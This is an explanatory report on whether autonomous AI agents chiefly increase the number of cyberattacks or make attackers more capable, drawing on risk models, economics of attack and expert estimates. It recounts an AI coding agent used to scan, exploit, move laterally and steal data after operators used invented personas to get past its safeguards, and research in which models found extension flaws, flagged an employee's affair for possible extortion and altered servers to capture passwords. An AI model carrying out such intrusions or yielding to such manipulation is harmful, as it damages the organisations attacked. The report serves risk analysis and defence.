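# Do autonomous AI agents multiply cyberattacks more than they make attackers more capable?

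## What attack volume and attacker sophistication mean

A cyberattack is an attempt to get into a computer system without permission in order to steal, spy, extort or destroy. Until recently, people did nearly all of the work, using software tools they had written or bought. AI agents, which are language models that use tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, can now do most of it themselves. Agents could let many more people run many more ordinary attacks, or they could let some attackers do what they previously couldn't. A rise in ordinary attacks would add to the losses that companies and public bodies already suffer every year. An attack that nobody could have mounted before might cause an unprecedented disaster.

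### How an intrusion works

An intrusion into an organisation's network usually has four broad stages. The attacker first looks for targets, for instance by scanning internet addresses for machines that run outdated software. They then get in, for example by using a stolen password, tricking an employee with an email, or exploiting a flaw in an internet-facing server. A single ordinary machine is rarely worth much, so they next move through the network, collecting passwords and higher permissions until they can reach the valuable systems. Finally, they copy the data out, encrypt it for ransom, or damage the systems.

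The standard reference for attackers' behaviour is ATT&CK, a public catalogue maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit. It sorts attacks on ordinary corporate systems under 15 "tactics", which are goals such as initial access, lateral movement (getting from one machine to others), exfiltration (stealing data) or impact (manipulating, interrupting or destroying systems). Techniques are the particular methods of reaching a goal. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 edition contains 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. Real attacks do not follow the tactics in order. An attacker may skip some and return to others several times, according to Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

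A known vulnerability is a published software flaw, usually with a fix that some users have not installed. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about it, so no fix exists.

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new vulnerabilities in 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker counted 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching code with AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of published vulnerabilities, and *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) also found that real attacks concentrate on a small, high-impact subset. The exploited share has held steady, so a doubled total still means that attackers use about twice as many vulnerabilities.

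Zero-days are far scarcer. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), a yearly review by Google's threat analysts, counts 90 that attackers exploited in 2025, within the range of 60 to 100 for the previous four years. The count excludes any that went undetected.

### Advising and executing

A chatbot can take part in an intrusion only as an adviser. A person asks how to scan a network, copies the answer into a terminal, reads the error message and asks again, and the attack stalls wherever the person cannot follow the advice. An agent does not need a person to relay commands and output. Its scaffold, the code around the model, runs the model's commands on a real machine, returns the output and keeps notes, and the model uses the output to choose its next command. Autonomous execution means that an agent carries out attack steps in this way.

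In an early case from September 2025, a spy group probably linked to China used Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, against about 30 organisations. According to MITRE's entry on the campaign, the agent scanned address ranges, wrote and deployed an exploit for a flaw in a public-facing server, extracted authentication certificates from configuration files, tried harvested passwords on other machines, created a backdoor account and sorted the stolen data. The human operators split the attack into separate tasks, invented personas to get their requests past the model's safeguards, and approved the final removal of data.

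Beginners seem to benefit much more from AI that carries out attacks than from AI that only gives advice. RAND, an American policy research institute, earlier measured the uplift from the language models of 2025, meaning how much access to them changed what an attacker achieved. Participants still struggled, and the uplift was statistically insignificant. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the AI of April 2026 makes offensive capability much more widely available, even to people without special expertise.

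Agents lower the skill floor, the least human expertise someone needs to carry out a given attack. This floor was falling long before language models. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* describes hackers who told the US Senate in 1998 that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. To the extent they could, they needed real skill. The essay contrasts them with "script kiddies", who ran tools that others had written and understood little about them. As those tools spread, the number of potential attackers grew. The essay predicts that AI will repeat this on a larger scale, partly because anyone can run a model with published parameters (an open-weight model) without the developer's safeguards. It also notes that AI systems do better in skilled hands, so a lower floor does not make all operators equally capable.

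The capability ceiling is the hardest attack that anyone can carry out at a given time. It can stay the same while the minimum skill needed to carry out an attack falls, and the number of people who can work near the ceiling is a separate matter. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) observes that cyber operations have rarely had the broad, lasting strategic effects that theorists expected. One reason is that attackers have struggled to assemble enough experts to run sophisticated attacks at scale. This shortage limits the number of hard operations as much as their difficulty.

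### A scale for attackers

Researchers often place attackers on a five-step scale of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, which RAND published in 2024. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reproduce the definitions, which come down to this:

| Level | Comparable human effort | Budget for the operation | Typical of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted "spray and pray" attacks |
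| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups; also insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied expertise, a year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

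The scale ranks operations, not organisations. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5, and a skilled hacker who launches untargeted attacks across the internet is running an OC1 operation. Murray and colleagues adapt the scale to people by using "OC3 actor" to mean someone whose operations reach OC3 at most.

RAND's scale combines funding, expertise, workforce, infrastructure and prior access into a single ranking, which RAND acknowledges is a simplification. This mattered little while attacks relied on human labour, because harder operations needed more people, money and time together. With agents, these no longer have to increase together. Each level is defined by comparison with a human team, so an amateur whose agent matches what ten professionals could do in several months is running an OC3 operation, possibly on something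 like an OC1 budget.

### What people mean by "sophisticated"

Attack volume is the number of attackers multiplied by the number of attempts each makes in a period. Attacker sophistication is harder to define because people use the word for at least three things, and agents affect each differently. The most useful definition is the difficulty of what an attacker can achieve, judged by the targets they can compromise and the techniques they can use.

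Attacker sophistication sometimes means the operator's skill. STIX, a standard format for exchanging information about cyber threats, includes a vocabulary called *6.11 Threat Actor Sophistication* that grades attackers from "none", a complete novice, to "strategic", someone who can plant vulnerabilities in other people's supply chains. A novice with an excellent agent would still rank near the bottom. The grade is separate from resources, because an attacker with minimal skill may have an organised crime ring's money.

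Sophistication sometimes means the novelty of the technique. An older vocabulary, STIX's *ThreatActorSophisticationVocab-1.0*, combines novelty with skill in its "innovator" grade, which is for the people who find most zero-days and invent new methods of attack. But a customer of a commercial surveillance vendor can use a flaw that nobody has seen before without any ability to find one. Charrier and colleagues attributed more of the zero-days of 2025 to these vendors and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups.

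Sophistication sometimes means how hard the target is to breach, which need not imply either of the other meanings. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged several routes into an organisation feasible even at OC1, including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and tricking staff. These routes work mainly because the defender has made a mistake, so a famous victim is weak evidence of a skilled attacker.

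News reports rarely distinguish these meanings. Belfer Center's *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations* lists banks, insurers, film studios and the Pentagon among the victims of attacks that somebody called sophisticated. The Cipher Brief's *Mitigating “The Legend of Sophistication” in Cyber Operations* complains that "if everything is sophisticated, nothing is." Victims may exaggerate in the hope of a larger insurance payout, and The Cipher Brief adds that security companies compete for attention when they publish their findings. The same incentives presumably affect accounts of attacks that use AI.

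Suppose a thousand hobbyists get an agent that lets each of them extort mid-sized companies as competently as an established criminal gang. Each hobbyist has moved from OC1 to OC3 and can hit targets that were out of reach a year earlier, so sophistication has risen steeply if it is measured by what each attacker can do. The companies already faced OC3 extortion and now face more of it, so from their perspective volume has risen. The hobbyists know no more about computers than before, they use old techniques, and the capability ceiling has not moved. Two analysts could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether AI "mainly makes attackers more sophisticated", because they define "sophisticated" differently. They can resolve this by asking how many attackers can now work at each level of difficulty, and whether anyone can do something that nobody could do before.

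### Yearly harm and single disasters

Murray and colleagues turn these ideas into arithmetic by splitting the risk from a given type of attack into four factors:

**expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success**

"Expected" means the average over many possible years, not a forecast for any particular year. The first two factors together are attack volume. In the nine risk models built on this decomposition, "volume uplift" means that AI raises the number of attacks, "efficacy uplift" that it raises their chance of success, and "target uplift" that it lets attackers go after larger, more valuable or better-defended victims. Target uplift is close to sophistication as defined above. Efficacy uplift falls between volume and sophistication, since an attacker who succeeds more often against the same victims with the same methods has improved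 but isn't doing anything new.

The chance of success is itself a product, because in these models an attack fails if any of its necessary steps fails. If an attack has five steps and each works 46% of the time, the whole attack works about 2% of the time. Raise each step to 63% and the whole attack works about 10% of the time. A fairly modest gain at every stage multiplies the number of victims by five. (The models leave out partial successes, such as stealing half of the data, and the authors present this as a first approximation.)

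An invented example shows what the formula captures and what it hides. Let 1,000 attackers make 10 attempts each in a year, let 2% of the attempts succeed, and let each success cost the victim $100,000. That makes 200 successful attacks and $20 million of expected harm. Agents could raise the figure to $100 million by any of three routes:

- **More attempts.** Each attacker makes 50 attempts instead of 10. There are 1,000 successful attacks.
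- **Better odds.** Each attacker still makes 10 attempts, but 10% of them succeed. Again there are 1,000 successful attacks, and a list of victims would look the same as under more attempts.
- **A rare disaster.** The ordinary attacks stay exactly as they were, at $20 million. In addition, each year now carries a 5% chance of one attack that does $1.6 billion of damage, which adds $80 million to the average.

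Expected harm is equal in all three cases, but annual losses would vary much more with the rare disaster. If ordinary attacks succeed or fail independently, then with more attempts or better odds, annual losses nearly always fall within about $10 million of the average. With better odds, they could reach $1 billion only if all 10,000 attempts succeeded, each causing a separate loss of $100,000. With the rare disaster, 19 years in 20 cost about $20 million, as they did before agents existed, and the remaining year costs $1.62 billion. In that case, there is a 60% chance that ten years of loss records would show no sign of the change.

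This is the difference between aggregate harm and catastrophic harm. Aggregate harm is the sum of losses from all attacks in a period. Catastrophic harm is a very large loss of life or property from one event or one linked set of events, and some AI laws set thresholds for it in deaths and dollars. A change can multiply aggregate harm without increasing catastrophic harm. It can also cause a rare catastrophe while total losses stay flat in most years.

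The assumption that attempts succeed or fail independently matters a great deal. If all 10,000 attempts in the better-odds case relied on the same flaw in one widely used product, they could all succeed in one year out of ten, when the flaw is open, and all fail in the other nine. The average success rate would still be 10% and expected harm would still be $100 million, but one year in ten would cost $1 billion, even though no single attack does more than $100,000 of damage. This example is extreme, but attacks do cluster in this way. Charrier and colleagues recount that in 2025 extortionists exploited Oracle's E-Business Suite, a package that many large companies run, weeks before a patch was available, then emailed executives at numerous organisations alleging that they had stolen sensitive data.

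Attacks that use the same agent may tend to succeed or fail together. If thousands of people point the same agent at the same network in the same way, the thousandth attempt adds almost nothing if the first has failed. But if there is a flaw that the agent can exploit, every network with that flaw is open to all of them at once. An anonymous commenter on the Schneier on Security essay applied similar reasoning to script kiddies in general, arguing that an increase in their number hardly matters because defences that stop one will stop them all, and where one gets in the rest can follow. That goes too far as a general claim, because attackers differ in persistence and in whom they target, and RAND notes that more attempts at a given level of capacity make it more likely that one succeeds.

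## Economic and mathematical arguments about what agents change

Many people and companies neglect basic security and still go years without a serious attack, though breaking into their systems would be easy. The usual explanation is that an attack takes somebody's time, and for most targets that time costs more than the attack would earn. If agents can do the attacker's work, this protection disappears.

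### The labour bottleneck

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) classes attacks by how their costs grow with the number of people attacked. The cost of a scalable attack barely depends on how many people it reaches. Phishing emails are the standard example. Once the attacker has the infrastructure, sending ten million costs hardly more than sending five million, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*. A targeted, or non-scalable, attack takes effort for each victim, so doubling the number of victims doubles the cost.

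Targeted attackers reach far fewer people, so they have to earn more from each. They need victims whose value is both visible and well above average, and such victims are rare. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) notes that knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

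Choosing victims is hard as well. A later article, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016), gives an example in which one potential victim in 10,000 would yield a profit and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attacks to cover costs. The attacker then has to find an observable sign that is 500 times as common among profitable victims as among the rest (1/20 divided by 1/10,000). By comparison, mammograms, after decades of work, flag women who have cancer only about 14.5 times as often as women who don't.

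By the same arithmetic, if the cost of each attack fell by a factor of 100, the attacker could break even with one success in 2,000, and the sign would need to be only five times as common among profitable victims as among other people. If the cost fell by a factor of 500, the attacker could choose victims at random without losing money. So a fall in labour costs widens the range of people worth attacking and also allows more attacks on the old kind of victim.

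Labour for the intrusion is only one of the attacker's constraints. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves rely on "money mules", who receive stolen money and send it on by an irreversible method. Each mule can be used for only one or two transfers, and Herley concluded that recruiting mules limited the trade more than stealing passwords did. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) gives a similar account of the current criminal market, where administration, customer management and cashing out are still major barriers to growth. Agents may help with administration, but they do not obviously help with recruiting mules. Extortion depends less on mules because the victim pays the attacker directly.

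### What agents make cheaper

Attackers have usually had to choose between depth, meaning a lot of effort on one valuable target, and breadth, meaning one generic attack on millions. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that language models will let them have both. They start from a simple formula:

**value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit**

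How hard a program is to attack depends only weakly on how many people use it. A program with 10,000 users is probably easier to attack than one with 10 million, but not 1,000 times easier. Attackers therefore concentrate on popular software, even though it has the best defences, and mostly ignore the "long tail" of obscure programs.

To test whether a model could make the long tail of little-used software worth attacking, the researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, the code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported flaws in 54 of them. The researchers confirmed 19, including three of high severity. The run cost $270, or $90 per high-severity flaw, excluding the human time spent checking. The researchers judged that this was still too expensive to be worthwhile for criminals.

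Models can also raise the profit per victim. Ordinary ransomware encrypts every victim's files and demands a payment, because tailoring the demand to each victim would take too long. In another experiment, Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the emails of 150 employees of Enron, the failed energy company, and it correctly identified one who was having an affair, which an extortionist could exploit. Processing the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars, but the researchers expected prices to keep falling.

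Some later cost figures are low enough to change the calculation. A prototype in *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) completed an attack for about $0.70 in model fees. *CyberChainBench* (2026) tests agents on smart contracts (programs that control money on a blockchain). Its average cost per case ranged from $0.37 to $14.92 depending on the model, and the cheapest model wrote better exploits than the most expensive one. These tasks differ too much from the Chrome experiment for a direct comparison. Still, if an attempt costs $5 and a small firm would pay a $1,000 ransom, the attacker breaks even with one success in 200.

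*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) bases its case on this kind of calculation. Defenders have long assumed that tailoring attacks to thousands of targets would cost too much. An agent can make such attacks profitable even if it fails most of the time, so agents can do a lot of damage without being expert hackers. This argument is about the volume of attacks, and it holds even if agents never raise the upper limit of what attackers can do.

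Both papers deal with criminals who want money and are short of staff. Carlini and colleagues expected little change for states, arguing that states already have the resources they need and that the models of the time were worse than human experts at finding and exploiting flaws. The claim about resources seems hasty, because Sulmeyer's point about the shortage of experts applies to states too. According to RAND, even the leading cyber powers can run only a handful of OC5 operations a year. If agents did part of these teams' work, states could run more of their hardest operations. The claim about models is less convincing now, since VulnCheck attributes most of the growth in published vulnerabilities in 2026 to people searching code with AI.

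Cost hardly matters to some attackers. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) compares attacks on scattered, poorly defended targets with attacks on a well-defended component that many financial systems share. Hardening the shared component can drive away attackers who want a profit, but it does little to deter a state that is preparing to cause disruption. Past attacks have been largely criminal and have done little lasting damage, so the paper concludes that they are a poor guide to a systemic attack, however many there are. If that is right, the labour argument is a good guide to aggregate harm but a much worse guide to catastrophic harm.

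### Weakly defended organisations

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) argue that "trailing-edge organisations" will notice the change most. These organisations run old software, have few security staff and are slow to install fixes, and there are many of them. In a British government survey that the paper cites, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Such firms have in effect relied on nobody bothering to attack them, and until now they have often been right.

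Murphy and Stone expect it to fail for three reasons. An attacker can leave one intrusion to an agent and start another, so each attacker makes more attempts. People who know little about computing can take part, so there are more attackers. Investigators lose some of the clues they use to identify culprits, such as reused malware, working hours and file-naming habits, so fear of arrest deters fewer people.

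The rise in attempts per attacker is the most convincing of the three because it requires only that existing criminals have more capacity. The claim about new attackers is more doubtful. Hughes and colleagues studied discussions on criminal forums and found that AI coding tools gave beginners little that ready-made scripts did not already provide. They also argue that people learn hacking partly for the company and the sense of identity, which a model does not replace. However, their evidence comes from an early stage of adoption, and a tool that helps write code is much less useful to a beginner than an agent that carries out the attack.

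Agents could make attackers either harder or easier to identify. An agent can work around the clock and write new code for each victim, which removes some of the clues investigators have relied on. But if the attacker uses a model hosted on a company's servers, the company can record every request. An open-weight model on the attacker's own machine leaves no such records, so the effect depends heavily on how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones.

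One objection is that attackers deliberately limit the damage they do, because a sufficiently damaging attack would force a government to respond. Murphy and Stone reply that restraint becomes harder to coordinate as the number of attackers grows, and that attackers are bad at predicting damage. After the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, the alleged attackers said they had not meant to cause widespread shortages. By the same reasoning, a rise in ordinary attacks could occasionally produce an exceptionally damaging one.

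Defenders get AI as well, but Murphy and Stone expect it to reach these firms late. AI makes it quicker to write fixes, but writing them rarely caused the delay. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, reports that software makers met its disclosure deadline for 96.9% of the issues it found. The delay comes afterwards, when each customer has to install the fix. AI could help by tracking which machines run which software, but every company's network is different, and someone has to pay to set the system up.

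### When attack and defence both grow

For firms that do respond to threats, it matters whether extra effort on both sides favours attack or defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found that the answer can change as investment rises. In their model of zero-days, a system contains N unknown flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender independently finds and fixes D. A flaw that the attacker has found remains usable only if the defender missed it, which happens with probability (N − D)/N. The attacker can therefore expect to hold this many zero-days:

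**A × (N − D) / N**

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker holds about 9 zero-days, because few of the flaws it found were also found by the defender. If each side finds 50, the attacker holds about 25. If each finds 90, the defender has fixed nearly everything and the attacker is back to about 9. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. More effort by both sides helps the attacker at first, while the defender's coverage has many gaps, but eventually leaves few gaps to exploit.

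The model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it. That is reasonable for a firm that installs every fix at once, but not for a trailing-edge organisation. At the other extreme is a firm that never installs fixes. Against that firm, an attacker can use the flaws that defenders have found and published as well as its own discoveries:

| Flaws found by each side, out of 100 | Usable against a firm that installs every fix at once | Usable against a firm that never installs fixes |
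|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 | 75 |
| 90 | 9 | 99 |

The last column is an upper limit, because it assumes attackers can turn every published flaw into a working exploit. It still shows that the same improvement in tools can make zero-days scarcer and ordinary attacks easier. From the second row to the third, well-run firms become safer while the worst-run firms become even more exposed.

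Two of Garfinkel and Dafoe's simplifying assumptions matter a lot here. They assume that programmers add no new flaws during the period, though in practice defenders have to find flaws faster than new ones appear. They also assume that attackers' and defenders' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will probably tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the short-run effect of automation was ambiguous, and their model does not settle the question.

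### Wider access and better peak performance

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better chips and algorithms, which lower the cost of training AI models. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. For example, training a system to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so those who spend the most reach new capabilities first. By the time individuals can afford a capability, the biggest spenders usually have a better one.

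In cyberattacks, the access effect adds attackers at each level of difficulty, and the performance effect raises the capability ceiling. The same technical progress produces both effects, so it makes little sense to ask which one AI causes. How much each effect matters can vary with the kind of target.

Pilz and colleagues point out that the performance effect fades when a task has a ceiling, beyond which a better model adds little. Breaking into a server with a well-known flaw is such a task. Once an agent can do it nearly every time, further progress makes the attack cheaper and more widely available but hardly more effective, so the only later growth is in the number of attacks. But against a well-defended network with few known flaws, a better agent may succeed where every earlier one failed, and whoever has the best agent keeps an advantage.

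The analogy with attackers is loose because the paper is mainly about the cost of training a model, and most attackers will never train one. They can rent, download or steal one. How soon a novice gets a capability therefore depends on developers' decisions about release and security as well as on falling costs. The biggest investors are also mostly AI companies, which can use their lead to find and fix flaws before weaker models can exploit them. The authors suggest this but warn that in some fields, such as biotechnology, attackers may have such a large advantage that better models would not be enough to defend against weaker ones.

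### Repetition: turning volume into capability

If sophistication means the difficulty of what an attacker can achieve, then trying many times can be a substitute for skill. Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

**1 − (1 − p)^n**

An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. If it succeeds 1% of the time, ten tries give it only about a 10% chance, but 300 tries give it a 95% chance. In general, an attacker with a small probability p of succeeding on each try needs about 3/p tries for a 95% chance of at least one success, and if p is zero, more tries don't help.

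It can be hard to tell a success rate of zero from a low one. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), five agents each attempted 22 real smart-contract incidents once, and none of the 110 attempts produced a profitable exploit. If all the attempts were equally hard and independent, that result would still be compatible with a success rate of up to about 2.7%. At that rate, 100 attempts would have a 93% chance of at least one success. The incidents surely differed in difficulty, so some may have been impossible for these agents and others only hard, and a single attempt by each agent cannot show which.

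How well repetition works depends on how many defences the attacker has to get past. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) treats a network as a series of independent layers, all of which must fail for an attack to succeed. If each of k layers fails with probability q, a single attempt succeeds with probability q^k, which is the p in the formula above. In one example, each of ten layers fails 43% of the time, so five attempts have about a one in a thousand chance of getting through. To hold the risk at that level against five million attempts, a millionfold increase, the defender needs about 17 more layers with the same failure rate, which is less than triple the original number in total.

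The formula can also be used to compare gains in skill with increases in the number of attempts. If a better agent gets past each layer 60% of the time instead of 43%, its chance of getting through ten layers is 28 times as high per attempt, which is about equivalent to making 28 times as many attempts. Against a single layer, the same improvement is equivalent to only 1.4 times as many. More attempts can therefore substitute for skill fairly well against weakly defended organisations, but poorly against the best-defended ones.

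The conversion fails when attempts share a cause of failure, as they may when many people use the same agent. Lohn notes that attacks by worms and botnets (self-spreading programs and groups of hijacked machines) typically all succeed or all fail against a given target. AI agents might vary their methods enough to make their attempts more independent. If they don't, an attacker who wants money can try other networks, but more attempts won't help one who needs to get into a particular power company.

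Detection also limits how much an attacker gains from repeated tries. If the agent with a 30% chance per try faces a 50% chance after each failure that the defender notices and shuts the attacker out for good, its chance of eventual success falls from near certainty to 46%. If the defender notices every failure, the chance is 30%, the same as for a single try.

Attackers who learn from their failures are more dangerous. In the layered model so far, an attempt has to get past every layer at once. Lohn also considers an attacker who works out how to beat one layer, remembers it and goes on to the next. With 15 layers that each give way on one try in 20, an attacker who starts afresh every time has practically no chance, while one who learns gets through after about 285 failed tries in total. The network's protection then depends on catching the attacker along the way. If the defender detects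 5% of attempts and then repairs every broken layer, the chance that any of 100,000 such attackers gets through undetected is less than 5%. With only two such layers, the same formula puts a single attacker's chance at about 14%.

Lohn describes these models as simplifications. They make defenses look stronger than they are by assuming that layers fail independently, when a stolen administrator's password may get an intruder past several at once. But they are also too pessimistic, because they ignore that a repair made after one attack keeps out other attackers who were relying on the same flaw.

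### Packaging: turning capability into volume

One person's gain in capability can also become a gain in the volume of attacks, as it did with the script kiddies. Once an expert's exploit is sold or leaked, thousands of novices can use it. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017, for instance, spread using an exploit that had leaked from the US National Security Agency.

Cybercrime was an industry long before agents existed. Hughes and colleagues describe how sellers of hard-to-use hacking tools began to offer customer support and then sold whole attacks as a service. Different groups now specialise in tasks such as breaking in or renting out hijacked machines. Beginners could therefore already buy much of what an agent would give them, which is a reason to expect less from agents than the labour argument suggests. The next step might be a "cybercrime-gang-in-a-box", which would let one person do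 the work of several specialised groups. The researchers consider this possible but found little sign of disruption on that scale.

Agents add the ability to adapt, so they can extend one expert's method to systems the expert never saw. A conventional exploit works only on the systems its author had in mind, and its user doesn't know what to do if something unexpected happens. Carlini and colleagues gave an agent control of five web servers running different software and told it to record users' passwords as they logged in. With the same instructions each time, it found and altered the right code on all five, although it failed to restart one of them. A human programmer could have done the same, but no single conventional script could easily have covered all five.

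Agents can sometimes replace the expert. When a software maker publishes a fix, the changed code reveals where the flaw was, but turning that into a working exploit used to take skill and time. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* reports that one of its authors exploited several serious known vulnerabilities within hours, using only the published descriptions, the history of changes to the code and Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model now more than two years old. A firm that takes weeks to install a fix therefore gives novices weeks to use that fix as a guide for an attack.

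Patching limits what packaging can do. Herley observed that mass attacks are easy to see and alert both defenders and rival criminals. A zero-day used by thousands of people will soon stop being one, and will then work only against those who are slow to install the fix. Anyone who wants it for one important target has good reason to keep it secret. Packaging therefore spreads old exploits far more readily than rare ones, and the extra attacks fall mainly on organisations that patch late.

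Not all of these organisations are careless. Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in 2014 in a widely used encryption library, had a simple fix that operators of ordinary web servers could install quickly. But Murphy and Stone recount that many firewalls and industrial control systems contained the same library, and their owners had to wait for the manufacturers to update them. The updates took weeks, and never came if the manufacturer had gone out of business.

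## Expert estimates of where AI adds most to attackers

The economic arguments give good reasons to expect more attacks, but they don't show how large the increase will be or which attackers will gain most. The most detailed attempt to estimate this is a set of nine risk models that Murray and colleagues published in December 2025 for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has published broader forecasts since 2024. The American security firm CrowdStrike expects moderately skilled groups to benefit most.

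### How the SaferAI models work

Each model combines a level of attacker, on the OC1 to OC5 scale, with a type of target and a method:

| Attacker | Scenario |
|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and fraudulent business emails |
| OC2 | Data theft and extortion using bought passwords |
| OC2 | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals |
| OC3 | Denial of service (flooding a system with traffic until it stops working) |
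| OC3 | Ransomware against small firms |
| OC3 | Ransomware against large firms |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure facility |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a large infrastructure facility |
| OC5 | Espionage against government, defence or communications |

The researchers favoured attacks that have been common in the past and left out combinations they considered unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. This let them start from real data, but the models therefore cannot capture amateurs using agents to reach targets that only states could attack before, which is one of the changes people most fear.

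For each scenario, the researchers estimated the four factors in their formula for expected yearly harm at three levels of AI. At the baseline, AI is of no real use to attackers. The middle level is the best AI of October 2025. At the highest level, which the paper calls "saturated", AI can reliably solve every task in two standard tests, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench has 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws from programmes that pay outsiders to report them. For October 2025, the researchers used top scores of 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench.

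The models use these test scores as indicators of AI capability. The estimators are asked how often attackers would succeed at a particular step, or how many people would attempt a particular kind of attack, if an AI could solve a given task and all the easier ones. The estimates are conditional on that capability, so nobody has to guess when AI will improve.

A Bayesian network links the answers. In this diagram, each box holds a quantity's possible values and their probabilities, and arrows show which quantities depend on which. Arrows run from the test scores to the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success at each step and the damage. If an attacker has to succeed at several techniques, the network multiplies the techniques' chances of success. If either of two independent techniques is enough, the combined chance is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B), so techniques that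 work 30% and 40% of the time give the attacker a 58% chance.

The estimators give a best guess and a plausible range for each factor. A computer picks one estimator at random, draws a value for every factor from that estimator's ranges, multiplies them together and repeats this many times. Taking all the values from one estimator preserves any general optimism or pessimism. The spread of the results shows how unsure the estimators are about average yearly losses, not how much losses would vary from year to year.

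Human experts made estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert made 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty, and gave a range and a rationale for each. The experts worked separately, discussed their estimates in a workshop and then revised them. Doing this for all nine scenarios would have taken too much expert time, so for the other eight the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

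### Measuring uplift

Two ratios separate better attacks from more attacks:

**efficacy uplift = chance of success with AI / chance of success at the baseline**

**volume uplift = (attackers × attempts per attacker, with AI) / (attackers × attempts per attacker, at the baseline)**

Target uplift, the ability to go after larger or better-defended victims, has no such formula. The researchers instead compared the two ransomware scenarios with each other and the two infrastructure scenarios with each other.

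They used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to work out how much each factor contributes to the change in harm. The method averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could change. Suppose AI doubles the number of attackers and quadruples their chance of success, raising expected harm from $1 million to $8 million. The amount attributed to each factor depends on which changes first. If the number of attackers doubles first, that adds $1 million and the better odds then add $6 million. If the odds improve first, they add $3 million and the extra attackers then add $4 million.

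Murray and colleagues avoid this problem by using logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. In base 2, a doubling counts as 1 and a quadrupling as 2, whichever comes first. The number of attackers therefore gets a third of the credit and the chance of success gets two thirds. In general, if AI multiplies factor i by gᵢ, then:

**share of factor i = log gᵢ / sum of the absolute values of all the logs**

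A factor that falls gets a negative share. If the number of attackers quadruples while their chance of success halves, expected harm doubles, and the shares are +67% and −33%.

These shares show how a change divides between factors, but not how big the change is. If every factor rises, a factor with a 60% share of a 1.2-fold increase multiplies harm by only 1.12, while one with a 20% share of a tenfold increase multiplies it by 1.58. Attack volume is split between two of the four factors, the number of attackers and the number of attempts, so its share is the sum of theirs. Volume can therefore be the main cause of an increase even if neither factor has the largest share.

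### What the models show

With the AI of October 2025, expected yearly harm rises above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest relative increase is in OC1 phishing, which the simulated experts attributed to AI's ability to write personalised emails and gather information about their recipients. Harm rises further at the saturated level.

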